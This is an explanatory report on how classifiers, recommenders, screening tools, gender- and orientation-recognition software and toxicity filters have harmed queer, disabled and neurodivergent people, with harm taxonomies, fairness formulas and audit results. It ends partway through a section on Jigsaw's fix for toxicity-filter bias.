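# Documented harms of data-science and machine-learning tools to queer, disabled and neurodivergent people

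## Who is affected, by which tools, and what counts as harm?

Machine-learning tools are computer programs that find patterns in past records and apply them to new cases. Companies, schools and public agencies use them to sort job applications, remove abusive posts, recommend videos, turn speech into text and pick out people for investigation. Since the late 2010s, researchers, journalists and users have documented cases in which these tools worked badly for queer, disabled and neurodivergent people, or treated them worse than others. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or do not ask chatbots for advice, summarises earlier findings that language systems perform worse on text that mentions LGBTQ+ people, that moderation systems flag such text disproportionately, and that filters remove it from the data developers use to train models.

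Many of the people affected by these tools also rely on them. *The Three Praxes Framework* (2026), a review of accessibility research, describes neurodivergent "power users" of generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) who depend on it to structure tasks, draft messages and save energy. It also reports that the software can work best for people who phrase their requests conventionally, which pressures neurodivergent users to imitate everyone else.

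### The people

Queer people are lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and non-binary people, and others whose sexuality or gender differs from the majority's. "Queer" was long an insult, and some of the people it covers avoid it. A neurodivergent person's mind works differently from the statistical norm, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia. Disability is harder to define, because the definition depends on whether one locates the problem in the person or in society.

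The medical model of disability attributes disadvantage to a person's impairment, while the social model attributes it to barriers set by society. If a deaf student misses a lecture, the medical explanation is that she cannot hear it, and the social explanation is that nobody provided captions. The choice of model affects what counts as harm. *Cripping AI* (2026), a paper on disabled people's experiences with AI, argues that many systems assume an ideal human standard and treat anyone who deviates from it as someone to fix. Its examples include software that corrects dysfluent speech and software that trains autistic people to behave like non-autistic people. Under the medical model, both are treatments, and the main question is whether they work. Under the social model, they may do harm even when they work, because they make the speaker adapt and leave the listener's intolerance unchanged.

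Neither the medical model nor the social model of disability fits every case. Chronic pain would still hurt in a society without barriers. Disability benefits often depend on a diagnosis, so people who reject the medical model may still need one.

Neurodivergent people disagree about whether they are disabled. *Understanding the Experiences of Neurodivergent Undergraduate Physicists Through Critical Disability Physics Identity* (2023) notes that many do not claim a disability identity. Some writers treat neurodivergence as a kind of disability, others as something separate that brings disabling barriers, and others as something that need not involve disability. A form that asks only "Are you disabled?" will therefore miss some autistic applicants, and no later analysis can identify them.

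People also disagree about wording. Person-first language ("a person with autism") puts the person before the condition, while identity-first language ("an autistic person") treats the condition as part of who someone is. *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2023) explains both as responses to a history of dehumanisation and says that usage varies by country, organisation and individual. According to *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (2024), most neurodivergent people prefer identity-first language because they regard neurodivergence as inseparable from the person. The firmest figure comes from research cited in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred identity-first wording. That result may not hold for people with dyslexia, or in other countries.

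The three populations overlap. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites a study that reported elevated rates of autism and other neurodevelopmental diagnoses among transgender and gender-diverse people. People who belong to two of these groups can face a problem that neither group faces alone. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) gives the example of blind non-binary people who use apps that describe photographs aloud. The apps recognise only two genders, and a blind user cannot look at the picture to check the description.

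### The tools

A classifier, such as a spam filter, assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers train a spam filter on messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and it learns which words and senders go with each label. It then scores each new message and moves those above a chosen threshold to the junk folder. A legitimate message that lands there is a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also more legitimate mail, so someone has to decide which error matters more.

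A recommender ranks items by how likely a person is to respond to them, often by comparing that person's past clicks with those of similar users. Facebook, for example, uses one to suggest groups to join. These suggestions can reveal what the system has inferred about someone. Wang and colleagues cite a woman with a traumatic brain injury who kept receiving suggestions for brain-injury groups, though she had not disclosed the injury. She found the suggestions "freaky" but thought they might help other people.

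Screening tools, such as software that scores résumés before a recruiter reads any, decide who advances to the next stage of a process. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that many American workers now apply for jobs through such systems. Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Her test for any screen, automated or not, is whether it measures what the job requires. A screen can fail that test even if it has no field for disability. For example, a screen that penalizes gaps in employment will penalize people who spent a year in hospital. The gap is then a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for an unrecorded trait.

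How people use the output of these tools matters more than the technical differences between them. For example, a classifier that scores speech for fluency is a novelty on a phone, but an employer can use the same scores to screen job applicants in interviews.

### Five types of harm

In *The Future of AI Can Be Kind*, a dissertation on teaching AI ethics, Register (2024) asked students to rate 30 cases of algorithmic harm. The students judged severity mainly by whether a case was clearly a matter of life or death, and they tended to find a problem more urgent when they could relate to it. By these standards, most of the cases that involve queer and disabled people would seem less severe and less urgent, because few are fatal and most students belong to neither group.

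Researchers have therefore tried to list harms systematically. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) contains the list most widely used among the studies of disability. It defines harms as adverse lived experiences that result from a system's operation. The team, mostly from Google, read 172 articles and frameworks, coded every description of harm, and grouped the codes until new sources stopped producing new themes. Two of the types, allocative and representational harm, had been standard terms in the field since 2017. The examples below come from research reviewed by Shelby and colleagues or Wang and colleagues.

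| Type | What happens | Sub-types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system depicts, labels or leaves out a group in ways that lower its standing | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying self-identification; treating social categories as natural facts | Someone planning a lesbian wedding searches for images and gets straight weddings |
| Allocative | A system withholds a job, benefit, income or other resource | Opportunity loss; economic loss | A gig worker declines an inaccessible task, and the platform may lower the worker's rating |
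| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for one group than for others | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit | A laptop's face login recognises a wheelchair user's cat but not the wheelchair user |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's control, safety, health or privacy | Loss of agency; technology-facilitated violence; diminished well-being; privacy violations | Software infers depression from a voice recording without the speaker's consent |
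| Societal | Effects build up across knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Information, cultural, civic, socio-economic and environmental harms | Signature-matching software wrongly flags the ballots of blind voters |

Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they coded, and they warn against treating the types as mutually exclusive. The face login, for example, takes up the user's time, can leave them feeling excluded, and could cost them wages if an employer required it to clock in. The team also acknowledges that its sources are academic and mostly Eurocentric, so harms that communities describe only in their own campaigns are missing.

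### What a review of disability research found

Wang and colleagues applied this taxonomy to disability. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for papers from 2019 to 2023 that combined "disability" with terms for AI and for harm or bias, and added a few sources from elsewhere. Of the 423 publications found, they excluded 347, mostly because they mentioned disability only nominally (150) or paid little attention to algorithmic harm (160). In the remaining 76, they marked 175 instances of harm and grouped them into 48 themes.

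Interpersonal harms were the largest type, with 61 instances. The most common sub-type was loss of service or benefit, with 28 instances across 17 papers. Allocative harms, such as lost jobs and income, made up about a tenth.

The earlier taxonomy had no category for three patterns. First, users often cannot verify the output. A sighted person can see that a photo caption is wrong, but a blind person who depends on the caption may act on the mistake. The second pattern is rushed or forced adoption of assistive technology, as when an institution replaces human interpreters with cheap automatic sign-language translation. The institution may then meet its minimum legal duty to accommodate Deaf people while serving them worse than before. Third, systems built to detect or remove disability legitimize the medical model. This pattern is more open to dispute than the others because it counts as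 harm only if one already considers the medical model flawed.

These counts describe a literature and do not measure how often harm occurs in the world. An "instance" could be a disabled participant's testimony or a researcher's comment, and it could concern a working product, a laboratory prototype or a hypothetical scenario. The first author did the annotation, and the team, following an interpretive tradition, did not seek agreement between coders. Wang and colleagues say their choice of venues favours harms that individuals can report, which may explain why allocative harms look rare, since a rejected applicant seldom learns that software made the decision.

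The sample is also narrow. Of the 76 publications, 72 came from ACM venues. The search for the word "disability" may have missed work on Deaf people that doesn't use that term. Blind and visually impaired people appear in 23 publications, but neurodivergent people appear in only five. The sample ends in 2023, before most of the growth in everyday chatbot use.

### How developers ordinarily test for fairness

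The usual test compares a tool's decisions between groups. Four measures are common, and hiring is the simplest example. Let G be a person's group, Ŷ = 1 mean that the tool selects the person, and Y = 1 mean that the person is qualified. P(A | B) is the probability of A given B.

The **selection rate** of a group is the share of its members whom the tool selects:

SR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = number selected in g ÷ number of applicants in g

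**Demographic parity** holds when the selection rates are equal:

SR(a) = SR(b)

**Equalised odds** holds when the tool treats equally qualified people alike. The share of qualified people it selects (the true positive rate, TPR) must match between groups, and so must the share of unqualified people it selects (the false positive rate, FPR):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

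The **four-fifths rule** is a looser version of demographic parity. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, so a tool passes when

lowest SR ÷ highest SR ≥ 0.8

Here is an invented employer with 300 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified and selected | 80 | 30 |
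| Unqualified and selected | 20 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50 | 42 ÷ 100 = 0.42 |
| True positive rate | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 | 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20 | 12 ÷ 50 = 0.24 |

The tool does not meet demographic parity, because the selection rates, 0.50 and 0.42, differ. It passes the four-fifths rule, because 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold. It clearly violates equalised odds, because it rejects 40% of the qualified people in group B and 20% of those in group A. An employer who checked only the four-fifths ratio would not notice that qualified people in group B are twice as likely to be rejected as those in group A.

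The measures can also conflict in principle. If q(g) is the qualified share of a group, then

SR(g) = TPR(g) × q(g) + FPR(g) × (1 − q(g))

Suppose equalised odds holds, so that TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

SR(a) − SR(b) = (TPR − FPR) × (q(a) − q(b))

The gap closes only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or if the tool's true positive rate equals its false positive rate. In the second case, the tool is useless because it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. A useful tool therefore cannot satisfy both conditions when the groups have different shares of qualified people.

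The choice between equalised odds and demographic parity depends largely on how far one trusts the label "qualified". Equalised odds treats that label as correct. If the label comes from past managers' ratings, and those managers marked down employees who avoided eye contact, a tool can satisfy equalised odds while repeating their judgement. Demographic parity does not use the label, so it also ignores real differences in qualification where they exist.

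The four-fifths rule is the only one of these measures with a long official history. It covers "any race, sex, or ethnic group" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The guidelines that contain it date from 1978 and do not apply to the duty under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 not to discriminate against disabled people (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). They may not last much longer, since National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* adds that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines conflict with the civil rights statute, and that federal hiring rules dropped references to them from 31 July.

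The statute's ban on disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, does not depend on the guidelines. A worker must show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

All of these measures require a record of who belongs to which group, but employers and developers seldom have this record for sexuality, gender identity or disability. Large US employers have had to report their workforce by sex, race and ethnicity since 1966, but even this requirement may end. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to end it, subject to public comment and final approval.

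### Kinds of evidence

A controlled audit tests a system from outside by submitting inputs that are identical except for one detail, such as a line on a résumé that mentions a disability charity, and comparing the results. If the results differ consistently over enough repetitions, the audit shows that the detail caused the difference. The finding applies only to that version of the system and those inputs, and it does not show how many real applicants lost a job. When the output is text, someone must also judge whether it is harmful, and who judges affects the result. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability harms in language models, used annotators with lived experience of disability, partly because earlier research had found that models underestimate harm compared with disabled raters.

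Interview studies start with people's accounts of what happened to them. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) reports interviews with 25 AI practitioners at one large software company about how they handle disability. Such a study can reveal a problem that no auditor had thought to test for, and show how people understand it and work around it. But interviews with 25 people at one firm cannot establish how common the problem is. Users usually cannot establish the cause either. For example, a creator whose video disappears has to guess why.

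A complaint to a regulator or in a lawsuit is one side's allegation. The EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints from workers each year (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). These cover every kind of workplace discrimination, whether or not software was involved. Complaints are still useful records because they tend to name the product, the dates and the decision, and they sometimes prompt the company to reply publicly.

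The weight of a court ruling depends on the stage of the case. When a US judge refuses to dismiss a case early on, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. That ruling can change the law for a whole industry, for instance by deciding that a software vendor can be liable, but it doesn't establish that the software discriminated against anyone. A judgment after trial includes findings of fact, while a settlement usually doesn't.

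Official assessments come from regulators, public auditors, ombudsmen and sometimes the agency that runs the tool. Bodies with legal powers can demand internal documents and complete case records, which lets them count errors across everyone a tool scored. Outsiders can almost never do this. Official bodies are limited by their mandates, so a data-protection authority may rule that an agency processed health data unlawfully without determining whether disabled people fared worse. An agency that assesses its own system also chooses which groups to compare, and a finding of no disparity by age or sex does not rule out disparities affecting groups it did not examine.

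## What goes wrong when software infers gender or sexual orientation from a face?

Automatic gender recognition usually works on photographs of faces. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) divides the process into four steps. The software first finds the face and crops it. It then rescales and aligns the crop and evens out the lighting. Next, it turns the face into numbers, most often from the positions of fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Finally, a classifier trained on photographs that people labeled in advance, almost always as male or female, uses the numbers to assign a label.

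Two training labels leave two possible answers. For any face, the classifier's scores add up to one:

P(female | face) + P(male | face) = 1

One of the two scores is therefore always at least 0.5, and the service returns the label that goes with it. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) found that commercial products never returned a gender with a score below 0.5. One product, Clarifai, gave a young woman standing beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A score of 0.99 for female means only that the face resembles the "female" training faces much more than the "male" ones, even though it looks like near-certainty. It cannot show that the person might be neither. Microsoft and Face++ returned no score, so developers using their services could not tell which classifications were close.

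It is also unclear what the software measures. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that researchers have not settled which features are informative, and that hairstyle seems to matter even in systems meant to analyze only the face. Their larger objection is that the software assigns gender labels using evidence about other things. Bone structure is at best a clue to someone's sex, and make-up to how someone chooses to appear, whereas gender, in their account, is how people understand themselves. For most people the clues match their gender, which is why the software usually seems to work.

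### What developers assumed

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined how gender recognition researchers defined gender. Keyes searched the archives of seven leading pattern recognition publications and found 58 papers, dated 1995 to 2017, that developed gender recognition or used it to test a more general method. Keyes then coded each paper for three assumptions about gender: that it has two values, that it cannot change, and that the body determines it.

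| Assumption | Papers focused on gender | Other papers | All 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender is binary | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Gender cannot change | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Gender is physiological | 82.1% | 40% | 60.3% |

The lower figures are mostly due to the many papers that never discussed whether gender could change. Those that did could be crude. One team wrote of a photograph that was tagged as female but classed otherwise by its algorithm: "we suspect it is a man in a wig!"

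Keyes also read 12 papers that used such software to study other things, mainly behaviour on social networks. None mentioned trans people or any limit in the definition of gender built into the software. One team had at least compared the output with users' descriptions of themselves. The output matched the descriptions of 82% of the 2,433 Twitter users whose profiles contained words such as "wife" or "mom", and 86% of the 2,033 whose profiles contained words such as "husband" or "dad". It therefore did not match for 14% to 18% of these users, most of whom had given no sign of being trans. Later researchers cited the comparison as evidence that the method was reliable.

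Several papers proposed using gender recognition to control access to toilets and changing rooms, alerting an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. A wrong label could then lead to a confrontation. Keyes points out that people already call the police on trans people in toilets, and that an automatic alert would make this more likely. These uses were proposals, and Keyes described most commercial applications at the time as little more than prototypes.

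### What trans people thought of it

*Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) reports telephone interviews with 13 trans people, three of whom worked in technology. The interviewers described possible uses for gender-recognition software in marketing, security and robotics, and asked participants how they would feel if it got their gender wrong. Seven thought this would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be about the same, and three thought it would be better.

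Several people in the first group said they could correct a person but not a camera. Others expected a computer's error to hurt more because computers are supposed to be objective. One participant knew that software carries its designers' biases, but this didn't comfort him because it meant that a whole team had got him wrong. Those who minded less tended to blame the machine. One said she would conclude that it was stupid and learn something about the people who built it.

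None of the 13 participants could think of a benefit to the people being classified, although one hoped that better designers might find one. They were mostly reacting to scenarios, and the researchers recruited them through Facebook groups, professional contacts and fliers in community centres, so the 7–3–3 split can't be generalised to trans people as a whole. The interviews are more useful for identifying problems that an error rate would miss, such as the fear that a camera might out someone at work.

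### The audits of commercial services

The best-known audit of gender recognition, Gender Shades (2018), focused on skin colour. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru assembled 1,270 faces, balanced by skin type and sex, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and reached about 35% for darker-skinned women. Gebru reports in *Race and Gender* (2019) that Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months.

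Gender Shades labelled the faces in its dataset as male or female, so it could show that a service misclassified Black women but could not record anyone as non-binary. It also did not report results for trans people separately. A company could have closed every gap the audit measured without knowing how its product treated trans or non-binary people.

Scheuerman and colleagues measured this the following year. They first studied the documentation of ten image-analysis services. Eight classified gender, all with two values, though Clarifai called its values "masculine" and "feminine" and described them as appearance. The team then collected public Instagram photographs that their owners had tagged with one of seven words for gender, such as #transman or #agender. They discarded photographs with blurred, filtered or partly hidden faces to give the software good conditions, and kept 350 per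 tag, 2,450 in all. They then compared each service's label with the tag. The table gives the share of photographs that each service labelled correctly.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
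| Microsoft | 100% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

On average, the services misgendered about 30% of the photographs tagged #transman and 13% of those tagged #transwoman, against about 2% of those tagged #man or #woman. Amazon's service classified more than a third of the trans men as female. The zeros in the last column required no measurement, because a service that can return only "male" or "female" misclassifies every person who is neither.

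Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few trans people, but the audit could not test this because the companies did not publish their data. The tags are also imperfect. Some people who used #man were probably trans, and people who post publicly under #transman may differ from trans men who do not. Some may have been early in their transition, for example, which would make the measured error rate higher than the rate for trans men as a whole. These problems with the tags could not plausibly account for a gap of 27 percentage points between #man and #transman.

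One genderqueer user had written in a photo caption, in capitals, that nobody should call them a girl or use "she", and every service with a gender classifier returned "female". A trans woman complained in her caption that she had spent an hour getting ready only for someone in a shop to call her "sir", and three of the four services classed her as male. Correct labels might please some people, such as a trans woman the team describes, who was having a hard day and whose photograph was labelled "lady" and "girl". Two systems gave different genders for Scheuerman, who is a man, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). The team would prefer companies to label visible features, such as long hair or make-up, instead of gender.

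Most of the audited companies have since changed their approach. Google's service had no gender classifier but attached words such as "woman" to pictures until 2020. IBM announced that year that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender label from its face service. Amazon kept its label but told developers that it describes appearance and that they should not use it to determine anyone's gender identity. The figures in the table therefore describe the products as they were in 2019, but Quaresmini and Zanotti still described the two-label design as typical in 2025.

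### Would a third label help?

*Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (Wu, Protopapas and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier with only two gender labels. It correctly labelled about 94% of the faces in a standard test set, but only about 52% in a set of 3,000 photographs that included more queer and non-binary people. Some of that drop was inevitable, since the classifier had no correct label for a non-binary face. The team then retrained the software with a non-binary class and reported 90% accuracy.

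There are good reasons to doubt that this would work as well on people in the street. The roughly 2,000 non-binary photographs showed only 67 people, all public figures listed on Wikipedia, and the three whom the paper pictures and names are drag performers. The researchers describe dividing photographs, rather than people, between training and testing. If the same person appeared in both, the software could have scored well by recognising a face it had been trained on. Adding a third label also still relies on the assumption that gender is visible. The software would still label a non-binary person who dresses like most men as male, and it might label a woman with a shaved head as non-binary. Quaresmini and Zanotti would instead let people correct the label.

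### Gender recognition in use

Most documented commercial uses have had trivial purposes. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that KFC and the Chinese technology company Baidu offered at 300 stores in Beijing. It guessed a customer's gender, age and "beauty" and suggested a meal. Baidu said a man in his early twenties would be offered a crispy chicken burger, wings and a Coke, and a woman in her fifties porridge and soya milk. Pinney and colleagues saw no reason why those guesses would predict what someone wants to eat.

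A wrong guess about gender does more harm when money depends on it. For International Women's Day in 2019, some ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. Any woman the machine classified as a man would have missed the discount, in front of anyone queuing behind her. The sum was small, but a system that used the same design for a larger benefit would exclude people in the same way.

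Some systems fail trans people even though they don't infer gender. Uber's identity check compares a driver's selfie with the photograph on file, and CNBC reported in 2018 that it had locked out trans drivers whose appearance had changed. This was an allocative harm, because the drivers could not work until Uber restored their accounts. The report relies on what drivers said, so it cannot establish how often this happened. Matching the photographs is technically difficult because hormones change both the shape and the texture of a face. An early attempt to solve this problem also caused harm. Hamidi and colleagues note that researchers built the first dataset of trans faces from people's online videos without their knowledge or consent.

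With airport body scanners, a human guesses the person's sex instead of the software. For years, US security officers had to choose a sex before each scan, and the software looked for anything unexpected on a body of that sex. A trans woman scanned as female could trigger an alarm at the groin and have to submit to a pat-down. The Transportation Security Administration announced in 2022 that it would switch to software that looks for weapons without needing that setting.

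### Guessing sexual orientation

In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that software could often tell gay people from straight people by their faces. They started from 130,741 public photographs on a US dating site and kept the clear ones that showed a single face. This left 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, with gay and straight men and women in equal numbers, as KQED reported. All of them were white. A neural network built to recognise individuals turned each face into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a classifier on those numbers to predict the orientation each person had declared on the site.

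Leuner (2019) summarises the scores in *A Replication Study*. Each is the probability that a human or machine judge would rank a randomly chosen gay person as more likely to be gay than a randomly chosen straight person of the same sex. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People, one photograph | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Neural network, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Neural network, five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |
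| Facial outline and features only, five photographs | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The result in the last row caused much of the trouble. Wang and Kosinski argued that people cannot easily change the outline of their face by grooming, so the signal there was probably biological. They linked it to the theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation and would also make gay men's faces slightly more feminine and lesbians' faces slightly more masculine.

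Two gay rights organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called the research "junk science". In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell examined the composite faces that Wang and Kosinski had published and saw differences unrelated to bone structure. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, for example, and the average gay man was more likely to wear glasses. Camera angle can also change the apparent shape of a face, by enlarging the chin or shrinking the forehead, and people tend to choose their angles when they photograph themselves. The three also ran a survey in which eight yes-or-no questions about grooming and lifestyle identified women's orientation with a score of 0.70, compared with the neural network's 0.71 from a photograph.

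Leuner's master's thesis at the University of Pretoria tested both accounts on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, with no restriction by race or country. The neural network scored 68% for men and 77% for women. The original effect therefore appeared again, though it was weaker for men than in the original study and was now stronger for women than for men. Leuner found no link between orientation and head angle, and the software still worked after he controlled for glasses and facial hair, which counts against parts of the critics' explanation. But he also blurred the pictures until little remained except patches of colour, and a model trained on these still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Lighting, background and make-up might explain those scores, but jaw shape can hardly do so.

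Leuner left open how much of the signal comes from anatomy. The title of a second replication, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), emphasizes presentation. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski himself stressed how much in a picture of a face is not biological, including self-presentation, image quality and head position. On present evidence, the photographs clearly contain information about orientation, but the hormonal explanation is unproven.

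If the software depends on how people present themselves on a dating site, it may do much worse on a passport photograph, or on someone who is hiding their orientation and has good reason to present differently. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics, reports that the classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures as on dating-site ones. But people choose their Facebook pictures too, so this result does not rule out the problem.

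In the same reply, they say they found the results disturbing and spent a long time deciding whether to publish them. They had used ordinary tools and public data, and they argued that companies and governments could already do the same, so the people at risk deserved to know. Alexander Todorov, one of the critics, thought the warning could backfire, because talk of reading faces might encourage repressive governments to try it even if it did not work.

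### Why a high score can mean mostly wrong accusations

Suppose someone runs such a tool on 1,000 people, 50 of whom are gay, and it correctly labels 80% of the gay people (its sensitivity) and 80% of the straight people (its specificity).

| | Gay | Straight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Cleared | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 people flagged, 40 are gay, which is 17%. The other 190 are false positives. They outnumber the correct flags because 20% of a large group is more than 80% of a small one. In general, if a share b of the population is gay, the share of flags that are correct is

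(sensitivity × b) ÷ [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

With b = 0.05, this gives 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19) = 0.17, so the tool would be correct for 17% of the people it flagged. With b = 0.5, as in a sample with equal numbers of gay and straight people, it would be correct for 80%.

A pairwise score such as 0.91 hides the problem because it is based on comparing one gay person with one straight person, so it is the same whether gay people are half of the population or one in a thousand. People in a crowd don't come in such pairs. Readers who took "91%" to mean that the software would be right about 91% of the people it labelled gay made an understandable mistake.

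Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but argue that a low share of correct flags should not reassure anyone. In their example, 70 of 1,000 men are gay and the tool has the 0.91 score. Of the 100 men it ranks highest, 47 are gay, compared with about seven in a random hundred. Of the top ten, nine are gay. Someone who wanted to persecute gay men and did not mind missing most of them could therefore work from a short list and usually be right. The 53 straight men in the top hundred would also be in danger. The example generously assumes that the tool performs as well on these 1,000 men as it did on the dating site, with five pictures of each man, but the basic point is sound.

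### Would a perfect tool be acceptable?

Much of the criticism above is about mistakes, and more varied training data might reduce some of them. Keyes argues that even a small error rate is unjust if the errors fall mainly on trans people, who already deal with similar ones on forms, at clinics and from strangers. A company that accepts this argument will try to make its software more accurate.

Better accuracy can also make these tools more harmful. A tool that identified gay people without error would be far more dangerous to them than one that is right 17% of the time. Leuner counted at least eight countries in which homosexuality or homosexual acts could be punished by death. Greater accuracy would also make software that detects who is trans more dangerous, and one participant in Hamidi and colleagues' study named reliable detection as the outcome she feared most. Gebru argues more generally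 that some tools can do harm simply by existing, however accurate they are, because they treat gender as fixed and discernible from the outside.

The objection is weaker for gender than for orientation. Most people show their gender openly and would lose little if software inferred it correctly, and some trans men and women might welcome a correct inference. People often have strong reasons to keep their orientation private, and it is hard to name a use for a face-based detector of orientation that would benefit the person in the picture.

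The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as face images, to sort individual people by their inferred sexual orientation or sex life, even if the inferences are accurate. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. The law-enforcement exemption is a notable gap given the history of police action against gay people. The ban does not cover inferences about gender, so it does not apply to a ticket machine that guesses whether a passenger is a woman.

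## Why do toxicity filters flag queer and disabled people's words?

A toxicity classifier scores text for abuse, usually from the words alone, without any information about the writer. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define toxic text as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, a classifier that gives each comment a score from 0 to 1. Websites can use such scores to delete comments, decide which ones moderators read first, or ask writers to reconsider before posting.

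Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) reported in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* that Perspective gave "I am a tall person" a toxicity score of 0.03 and "I am a person with mental illness" a score of 0.62. A site that hid everything above 0.5 would have hidden the second sentence.

### How a word becomes a warning sign

A toxicity classifier learns from comments labelled toxic or harmless. During training, it picks up patterns that help predict the labels, and the simplest patterns are often single words. The word "gay" appears often in toxic comments because people use it when attacking gay people. If the training data contain too few everyday comments in which gay people use the word, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Borkan and colleagues add that labellers' prejudices, or the way developers choose comments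 for labelling, can have the same effect.

Hutchinson and colleagues, who worked at Google, found this kind of imbalance in a public collection of comments that Jigsaw had released. Labellers had marked 1,030 of the 4,889 comments that mentioned psychiatric or mental illness as toxic, or 21%, against 8% of all comments. As odds, that is

comments mentioning mental illness: 1,030 ÷ 3,859 = 0.27

all comments: 0.08 ÷ 0.92 = 0.09

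Comments that mentioned mental illness had about three times the odds of being labeled toxic, but 79% of them were harmless. The mention helps predict the label of an unread comment, but a classifier is wrong to apply the same penalty to a sentence that contains nothing hostile.

The words that appear around a term also affect what a model learns about it. The team looked for terms that were unusually common in comments about mental illness, after balancing the toxic and harmless comments so that toxicity alone could not explain the result. Apart from names for the condition itself, the strongest associations were with homelessness, guns and drugs, ahead of treatment words such as "therapy". A model trained on such text learns to associate mental illness with crime and addiction.

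### What Jigsaw found and changed

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and traced their bias to imbalances in the training data. In Jigsaw slides from 2019, posted by the conference organiser Data Council, the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 for toxicity.

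As a remedy, Jigsaw set out to train the classifier on neutral sentences containing words such as "gay". It added 4,620 examples from Wikipedia articles, which it assumed to be non-toxic, to the original 127,820. The additions made up less than 4% of the data.

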